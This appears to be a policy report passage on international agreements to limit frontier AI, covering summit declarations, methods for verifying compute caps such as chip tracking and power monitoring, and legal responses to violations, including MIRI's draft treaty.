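Britain hosted the first in a series of summits on civilian AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summits' declarations are not binding and provide no way to check whether signatories keep their commitments.

| Declaration | Supporters | United States | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; cooperation on research |
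| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Work towards common thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI; little on catastrophic risk |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes | Wider access, economic benefits and voluntary cooperation |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | No | No | Mandatory testing; explore an international institution |
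| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | No | No | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms and incident reports |

In Seoul, 16 companies also promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. One of them, Zhipu AI, was Chinese. Several missed the publication deadline without penalty. The G7 group of rich democracies has a voluntary code for developers, the Hiroshima process. It updated the code's reporting framework in May 2026, but the texts its leaders issued in June did not refer to it.

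Finland and Norway led the most ambitious declaration so far, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider creating a body that would write standards, make verification possible and call governments together once models pass agreed levels of capability.

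Reports give different numbers of signatory countries because the list stayed open. The 21 September version listed the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so counting names gives a higher number. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. By 13 October, more than 30 countries had signed, most of them European, according to Komaitis (2026) in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*.

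The Call for Control is the best evidence so far that Europeans can agree on AI safety with governments that do not share their ethical guidelines. The first signatories included Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Dubai's facial recognition network would be hard to reconcile with European rules, but the Call for Control avoids this conflict by addressing only a danger that its signatories agree on. It requires human control and respect for international law, and omits other parts of the European guidelines, with no mention of privacy, discrimination, surveillance or human rights.

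However, most of its demands are addressed to parties other than the signatories. A prime minister who calls on companies to accept mandatory tests has not promised to require them by law. Few signatories host a company that trains the most capable models, so most would give up little if the demands became law.

The Paris Declaration has fewer signatories, but they include companies that would have to change what they do. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatory states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies that signed include France's Mistral AI and three American companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, although the United States did not sign. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers are also absent.

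The developers commit to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, "including during training and internal use". The Council of Europe's convention mostly exempts that period. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. The wording is softer on independent evaluation, which developers will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and on incident reports, where the signatories will consider "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration does not assign anyone to check whether a shutdown mechanism exists or works.

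Britain wants to bring the largest powers back into the talks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he hoped to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies that includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on 30 November, proposes a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. No government has signed it yet. The G20 works by consensus and normally issues political declarations, so the compact is unlikely to be a treaty. The independent checks would be new for the United States and China, neither of which has so far agreed to let outsiders examine its developers' models under an international arrangement.

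### Which forum should lead

Some people want the United States and China to agree first. According to the UN panel, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15%. An agreement between them would cover most of that computing power, and two governments can settle a text faster than 193. But it would depend on two leaders. The first official American-Chinese dialogue on AI, in May 2024, had no second round before Biden left office. They could also write rules that protect only each other. The incident channel already raises this problem, since neither government has promised to pass on a warning to Europe, where an escaped model could do just as much damage.

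China says it prefers to work through the UN. In September a foreign journalist asked its foreign ministry whether the new channel's narrow focus on safety and alerts meant that China had moved towards the American approach. The spokesperson answered that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China has since negotiated with Washington while gathering members for WAICO. These efforts are not necessarily inconsistent, because China can count on support from many poorer countries at the UN, but only the United States can offer it chips or restraint.

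Fairness is a stronger argument for universal membership than speed. An AI disaster could affect countries that had no part in causing it, and many of them have nowhere else to object. However, governments ranked capacity-building ahead of safety in the UN's consultations, so a treaty acceptable to all 193 UN members would probably have to offer substantial assistance and set few limits.

A coalition of the willing, such as the group behind the Call for Control, can start sooner and go further. However, the Call lacks the trade restrictions and the fund that drew other countries into the Montreal Protocol. Unless its supporters reward countries for joining or penalize them for staying out, the countries that most need limits can ignore it and still benefit from whatever safety the members provide.

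Komaitis argues for a fourth approach, a network with no central body. The internet is run this way, with one organisation developing its technical standards and others assigning addresses within each region. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own emergency teams, and from 1990 an international forum connected them. Komaitis wants AI safety institutes to develop in the same way, so that a test in London is comparable with one in Nairobi and a flaw found in one country becomes known in the others. Governments now depend on the companies they regulate for evidence, and national institutes would reduce that dependence.

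This is a good plan for testing and for sharing information about flaws, but it is much less convincing for setting limits. Networks that refused the internet's common standards cut themselves off from everyone else, so operators had a selfish reason to comply. A state that secretly trained a forbidden model would not be cut off in this way and might gain a great deal. Komaitis also acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, which makes it easier for a few powerful states or companies to withhold what the network needs.

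The choice of forum therefore depends on the task. Limits on frontier models have to begin with the United States and China, because agreement among other countries would not make up for the absence of either. Shared tests and incident reports can begin with any group of competent countries and spread to others. The UN is better placed to establish facts that rivals will accept than to negotiate restrictions. Countries are also competing for prestige, and having WAICO's headquarters in Shanghai gives China prestige even if the organisation never sets a rule.

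### What signatures reveal about limits

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026, founded WAICO in July and signed the Call for Control in September. It could do all three without breaking a promise, because none of them restricts what it may do. The signatures show that it wants good relations with Washington, Beijing and Brussels, but they reveal very little about which limits on AI it would accept.

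The United States and China both supported the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which asked for nothing specific. Neither signed either of the two declarations of autumn 2026, which at least name things that companies should do. Their joint commitments on nuclear and military AI concern decisions that both say humans already make. The agreements they have supported therefore have almost no "depth", the term Downs, Rocke and Barsoom use for how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Perfect compliance with all of them would not show that either country could keep a limit on frontier models.

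Refusals can be more informative, if the reasons are known. The United States and Britain both rejected the Paris statement of February 2025. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit against excessive regulation, whereas the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity and did not adequately address national security. Britain later signed the more specific Paris Declaration, but the United States did not. A table of signatures would have put the two countries on the same side in 2025, although they wanted nearly opposite things.

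The leading powers may still accept limits, since governments rarely announce a concession before they know what they will get for it. In 1984, nobody could have predicted from the documents Moscow had signed that it would agree to the INF Treaty three years later.

Actions that put a government at some disadvantage are better evidence of its commitment than further declarations. If China or the United States used the new channel to report an accident it could have kept secret, it would accept embarrassment for the sake of the arrangement. Letting the other side's experts observe a safety test would be a larger step, and agreeing to a measurable limit with a set date would be larger still. By early December 2026, neither government had publicly taken any of these steps.

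## How compliance with limits on AI could be checked

Before accepting a limit on frontier AI, the United States and China would each want to know whether they could catch the other cheating. Engineers have studied how to detect cheating mainly for limits on compute, and in 2026 they tested several methods on real chips.

### Why inspectors would count chips

A developer needs algorithms, data and compute to train a frontier model. Algorithms and data fit on disks that anyone can copy and hide. Compute is harder to hide because it requires thousands of advanced chips, which fill a building, use as much electricity as a small town and need a large cooling plant.

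Advanced AI chips come from very few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors could therefore count nearly every new chip by watching a small number of factories. They would not need to agree on ethics to do this, because a Chinese and an American inspector who disagree about what makes an AI system harmful will still count the same number of chips in a hall.

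Compute is only a rough indicator of danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that even solid proof that a model stayed below a limit on operations does not show that the limit addresses the original concern.

### How small a cluster inspectors would have to find

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity on average.

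1. One chip then performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.
2. A cluster of 100 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁶.
3. It reaches the cap after 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁶) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.
4. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs a tenth of that time, about 29 days.

The table combines this calculation with Koopmanschap and Barten's description of how clusters of different sizes look from outside. It also includes a cap 1,000 times higher.

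| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | View from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 790 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 79 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 7.9 years | An unusually large cooling plant for the building |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 290 days | A huge site that is difficult to conceal |

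About 80 chips running for a year would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations, while exceeding a cap of 10²⁷ would take about 80,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found caps at both ends of this range in published proposals. The cap that negotiators choose therefore determines whether inspectors have to look for sites the size of a shipping container or of an industrial plant.

The lower cap would also prohibit training runs of a size that companies have already completed. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

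### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, one of two broad overviews of verification methods, draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. It divides the inspectors' task in two. They must confirm that declared uses of compute are what the developer claims and that they follow the rules. They must also confirm that nobody is using compute without declaring it, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. Six layers would supply the evidence:

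1. security features inside AI chips, which could record what the chips do;
2. taps on the network cables between chips;
3. sensors outside the chips, such as power meters;
4. programmes for whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. the work of national intelligence agencies.

If states fully developed all six layers, each could verify compliance by itself, and a cheating state would have to defeat them all. According to the overview, states could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Inspectors also cannot use a power meter or network tap to monitor a building they have not found.

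The other overview, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimates that the vast majority of verification methods need years of research. Its outlook is still hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, if inspectors can walk through a data centre, they do not need chips that report their own location. But the difficulty then becomes political instead of technical, because governments would have to let the inspectors in.

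| Method | What it can detect | Readiness in late 2026 | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Chips that never reach a declared site | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones | Who buys chips and where they go |
| Location signals | Chips in the wrong region | Feasible, but not compulsory | Approximate location |
| Satellites and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Researchers already use them | Size of the site |
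| Inspections of declared sites | Missing or additional chips | Feasible now | Layout and capacity |
| Power sensors | Undeclared kinds of work | Tested on single chips, simulated for data centres | The kind of work |
| Built-in chip features | What a chip has run | Partly on sale, but not secure against a state | Potentially code, data and models |
| Network taps | Undeclared data entering or leaving | Designed | Only fingerprints of the data, at first |
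| Re-running samples | False accounts of a training run | Designed | Code, data and models, inside a secure facility |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know | Feasible now | Anything that staff know |

### Tracking chips from the factory

A register would record every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and inspectors would investigate any that disappeared on the way. The chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave around a million untraced, enough for 10,000 clusters of 100 chips.

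Smuggling can leave a register of chips incomplete. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities, traders in Southeast Asia and a large importer already under US scrutiny. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. These cases are an imperfect test of a treaty because China has no duty to help enforce American export controls. Under a treaty it would have to help, but its help would be of little use if the government itself were hiding the chips.

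Governments could also require cloud companies to report large customers, much as banks report suspicious payments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this comparison does not hold for a company that runs its own chips on its own premises, because it uses no intermediary.

Chips could also help verify their own location. A server sends a chip a request, the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the area. Such checks could help the US agency that enforces export controls, which has found it almost impossible to stop smugglers because it has so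 few resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Such a signal can show that a chip is probably in Singapore rather than Shanghai, but not what it is computing. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that signals backed by physical inspections were the most feasible way to locate chips. It predicted that they would produce leads for investigators at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and argued that people had paid too little attention to their shortcomings.

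Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and use it elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which the maker would record before sale. The method recognised up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. Nobody has yet shown that it works for millions of chips, or for chips that have aged.

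No law requires location signals yet. The US Chip Security Act would, but in November 2026 it was still a bill. The American semiconductor industry's association had called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told a congressman that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia already has software that can show where its chips are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, but it works only if the customer switches it on, and a state that wanted to hide chips would leave it off.

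### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can observe a state without its permission, and they work well for finding large data centres. A cluster of 10,000 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, where a row of cooling towers is conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones in the sample.

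Electricity records have the same limit. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so investigators could check each of them. But a cluster of 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-sized commercial customer, and there are millions of those. Investigators would also need the local power company's help, which a cheating government could forbid. Even a large, steady load proves little by itself, because cryptocurrency miners and some factories use electricity the same way.

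These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They add that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study with public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in three days, so satellites can support such a cap but cannot be the main way to verify it.

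### Inspecting declared data centres

Inspectors could begin work at declared data centres almost immediately. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they would count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Like the inspectors who watched missile factories, they could do this without learning how the equipment works. The counts and cameras would also not show them what the chips were computing.

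Inspectors could rule out some forbidden work, without seeing any code, by slowing the connections between chips. In one version, they would divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. This would prevent the groups from working together efficiently on a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Each group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little network capacity.

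This idea would work better for a high cap than a low one. At the speeds assumed above, a single group of 128 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 226 days. Developers are also learning to train models over slower connections, which would weaken the restriction further.

### Measuring power and current

Training leaves a pattern in the electricity that a chip uses. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity. Software told training apart from ordinary use of a model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

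Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways. Without prior examples of the disguise being tested, a detector still caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that flags when the current a chip draws looks different from recordings made during permitted work. The method therefore needs no examples of cheating. In the test, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

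That is a good result for one chip, but 10,000 chips with the same false-alarm rate would give inspectors about 27,000 false alarms a day. An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be weather forecasting rather than AI training. In the worst failure in Kimpson's tests, the recording of permitted work included some training, and the monitor then missed hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves. The model in the experiment was also tiny by frontier standards, with 168 million parameters.

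Nobody has tested these ideas on a real data centre, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated one. Chips in a large training run compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In the simulation, a meter on the building's supply detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of disguised runs. Small-scale training with this disguise also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

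Estimating how much computation took place is harder than recognising training. The energy a chip uses is roughly the number of operations times the energy per operation, plus overhead. Operators can lower the energy per operation, for example by calculating with less precise numbers, so the same amount of electricity can cover very different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. Under the strictest conditions, which included re-running the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

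If 5.9% of capacity were unexplained at a site with 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the unexplained work could reach 5.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. That would add up to 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days, but reaching 10²⁷ would take more than 50 years. Power meters are therefore useful for checking a high cap, but checking a low one also requires other methods.

### Security features inside chips

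A chip that kept a protected record of its own work would supply the most exact evidence. Some of the components are already on sale, such as "confidential computing", which isolates code and data from the machine's owner. However, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that commercial products are not designed to withstand physical attacks, and a state under inspection has the chips in its own buildings and can take them apart. Ordinary usage statistics from the chip are even less reliable, because the operator's software reads them and could falsify them, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out.

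Each side must also trust the manufacturer. In 2025 the US government was exploring location tracking for chips, and the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to discuss it, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). China's internet regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and "remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). A feature that can verify a treaty may look to the other side like a tool for spying or sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if chips can also enforce rules, several parties should have to approve each use of that power.

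Engineers could place a separate secure processor next to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Both sides could help design and examine the processor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Security features built into new chips would take years to reach the market, and inspectors would still have to deal with the millions of older chips that lack them.

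### Fingerprinting network traffic

A data centre has far fewer cables to the outside world than it has chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would sit on all of these cables. It would calculate a fingerprint of all the data that passes through, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the codes, and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspectors would pick some codes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data to be checked in a secure facility.

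Random checks can reveal even rare lies. Suppose the operator misreports 0.1% of its records. Each check then has a 99.9% chance of missing the false records, so the chance that 3,200 checks all miss them is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%. The inspectors would therefore have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

The design uses optical splitters to let each side observe the relevant signals, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other might have manipulated. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little compared with the price of a data centre. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building by cable. It would not stop the work itself, and guards would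 have to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a disk.

### Re-running samples of declared training

Inspectors can also test a developer's account of a training run. During the run, the developer saves snapshots of the model, along with the code and data it used between them. Inspectors choose a few pairs of consecutive snapshots at random, repeat the training from the first snapshot in each pair, and compare the result with the second. If the two match closely, the developer probably did the work it declared.

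Inspectors would then subtract the confirmed work from what the chips could have done. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips, or 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can account for 650,000. The remaining 70,000 chip-hours are enough for about 10²³ FLOP at the speeds assumed above. That is a tenth of the cap, so ten such months would reach it. Inspectors would have to keep a running total of unexplained chip-hours for each site, and add up the totals of sites that might be working together.

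Re-running a developer's computations exposes more secrets than any other method of checking compliance, because it requires the developer's code, data and unfinished models. The parties would need a special data centre that all of them trusted not to leak these secrets, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". Chips also do not always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors must tolerate small differences without allowing developers to use that tolerance to hide cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting code and data made to deceive a re-run as an unsolved problem.

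### What staff could reveal

Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can uncover almost any violation, including hidden sites that no instrument would find. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

If each person in a secret project independently has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, a project with 200 people has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of being reported within a year. With 20 people, the chance is about 18%. A low cap therefore weakens these methods too, because 100 chips in a container need very few staff. The number of staff needed will also shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

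Potential whistleblowers do not decide independently, because a government can select loyal staff, watch their families and punish anyone who talks to a foreigner. Whistleblowers are likely to be more common in Europe or the United States than in China, so Western governments might suspect that relying on whistleblowers exposes only their own violations. Intelligence agencies would partly correct this imbalance, but a government that uses secret intelligence to accuse another may not be able to show its evidence to the other parties.

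### Why a fixed cap loses its effect

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, after four years. A few months later, a developer could train it without breaking the cap.

The parties could compensate by lowering the cap, but to keep the same capability out of reach they would have to reduce the cap from 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. A cluster of 100 chips would then reach it in 32 days instead of 290, and 11 chips would reach it in about 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first. Registers and the monitoring of declared sites depend less on cluster size, because inspectors deal with each chip individually. Faster chips would make the search even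 harder, since the same compute would fit into a smaller building.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes advanced AI easier to build. Inspectors cannot count ideas as they count chips, so they would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. The ban would also be difficult to define, because a method that makes a translation program cheaper to train may do the same for a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states could check compliance with such a ban, and acknowledges that others could misuse the verification methods or learn from them how to avoid detection.

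Without such a ban, a cap would mainly delay the first dangerous models. It would also keep developers from combining better algorithms with ever larger clusters.

### Commitments on rights, bias and surveillance

Methods that count chips do little to check compliance with most of the European guidelines. If a police force trained a facial recognition system on eight chips for a week, it would use about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly one five-hundredth of the cap, so inspectors would have no reason to look for the chips. Even if they found them, they could not determine from a power meter whether the police were searching for an abducted child or a protester.

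Bias is also hard to detect from outside. A system that ranks job applicants may be fair in one country and unfair in another because the applicants differ or employers use the ranking differently. An inspector would need to see the decisions and know the sex, age or ethnic origin of the people they affected. Such records are more sensitive than a count of AI chips, and European law itself restricts who may see them.

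Inspectors could test some properties of a declared model. Confidential computing might let them run an agreed test without seeing the model's inner workings and confirm that the developer uses the model they tested. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the science of such tests as still in its early stages. Testing a model also cannot show how an agency uses it. For example, a right to human review is meaningful only if an official actually examines the case and has the power to change the decision.

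A few commitments are easy to check from outside. Anyone can test whether an image generator labels its pictures as AI-generated or refuses to make nude images of real people. For most rights against the state, the evidence comes from court files, purchasing records, complaints and journalism. A government can block much of this evidence by closing its police archives to foreigners and imprisoning journalists, whereas it cannot stop a satellite from photographing a data centre's cooling towers.

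Verifying compute can threaten the rights Europe wants to protect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could concentrate information and power, and that governments could abuse better lie detectors if inspectors started using them in interviews. European negotiators would have to insist on rules about whom inspectors may question, what they may ask and who may keep the answers.

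## What could be done about a state that breaks or refuses an agreement

International law allows a wider range of responses to a state that breaks a treaty than to one that refuses to join. If inspectors find a hidden data centre that breaches the treaty, the other parties may respond with some acts that would otherwise be unlawful. If a country with thousands of AI chips declines to sign, they may use only measures that are lawful anyway, because that country has broken no obligation.

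### Responses from consultation to force

| Response | Legal basis and limits | Who could use it | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation and publicity | None needed | Any government | Denial, and a demand to see the evidence |
| Loss of benefits, such as votes or shared compute | The treaty's own terms | The parties, or a body they create | Withdrawal, or a search for other suppliers |
| Suspension of the treaty | Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, after a material breach | Parties only | An open race |
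| Countermeasures, such as freezing state assets | The law of state responsibility; temporary, proportionate, no force | States that the breach injures | Similar measures in return |
| Trade restrictions | World trade law forbids most of them but has a security exception | Large markets | Tariffs, or a ban on selling critical materials |
| Export controls | National law, with the same exception | The few countries that make chips and the equipment for them | Smuggling and home-made substitutes |
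| Sabotage | Usually unlawful | States with strong intelligence services | Better-protected sites, and sabotage in return |
| Military force | Self-defence or Security Council approval | A few military powers | Retaliation, possibly war |

Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, a party that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the others and wait at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could pass a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so an AI treaty should set its own, much shorter deadline.

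The International Law Commission set out the rules on countermeasures in 2001. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It must end when the violator complies, and it may not breach fundamental human rights. If China secretly trained a forbidden model, the United States could stop honouring a separate agreement to share research, but it could not imprison Chinese students.

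The International Law Commission applies much the same test as Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, counting every party as injured if a breach radically changes the position of them all. Under a limit on frontier models, even a small party with no AI industry could therefore probably respond. Under a treaty on rights, by contrast, other parties may demand that a government stop using AI to persecute its own citizens, but the Commission left open whether they may take countermeasures. Governments have acted anyway. In 2022 the EU and its partners froze the Russian central bank's reserves, about €210 billion of them in the EU, although Russia had attacked Ukraine and not them.

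Trade restrictions can also be used against states outside the treaty. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow a member to protect its essential security interests in an "emergency in international relations", and in 2019 a WTO panel decided that it could review whether such an emergency existed. Nobody knows whether a race to build dangerous AI would qualify. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved, which makes retaliation a greater worry than a lawsuit.

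The UN Charter allows force only with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack, and any harm might be months away. The Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. A cyber operation that wrecks a power station probably counts as force. An operation that temporarily disables a few servers might pass as a countermeasure, but only against a state that has broken an obligation.

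### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that is the most detailed attempt to write such responses into a treaty. MIRI is an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Under the draft, the parties would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially decades.

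| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs advance approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in declared facilities under monitoring |
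| Research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train | Monitored or banned |

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speeds assumed for verification, they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so they would reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months and 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years. A group with a cluster too small for monitoring could therefore download an existing model and break the limit on further training within a year.

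The draft gives most power to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, and whose decisions require consensus. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training and proposes new limits. In an emergency its head can change the limits at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A party's national agency must penalise researchers who do banned work. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but few states recognise it. The draft would have Taiwan accept inspections without becoming a party, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

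An accusation would lead to the following steps:

1. The accused state acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. The Council can order a short-notice inspection, and the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A party can face up to 20 such inspections a year.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions.
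4. As a last resort, a party may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. It must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the action to take territory or change a regime.

Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own soil or a finding against themselves. The Council could discipline Brazil, for example, but not the two states whose cheating would matter most. If one of those two cheated, the other could only act alone. It could take a Protective Action without approval in advance, and could then block a finding that it had gone too far.

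An earlier version avoids this problem in theory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders, proposes a 15-member council that could order an inspection by majority vote. Britain, France, the United States, China and Russia would have permanent seats. The later draft gives no European country a seat at first, although the Council can add members. Under that draft, a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector.

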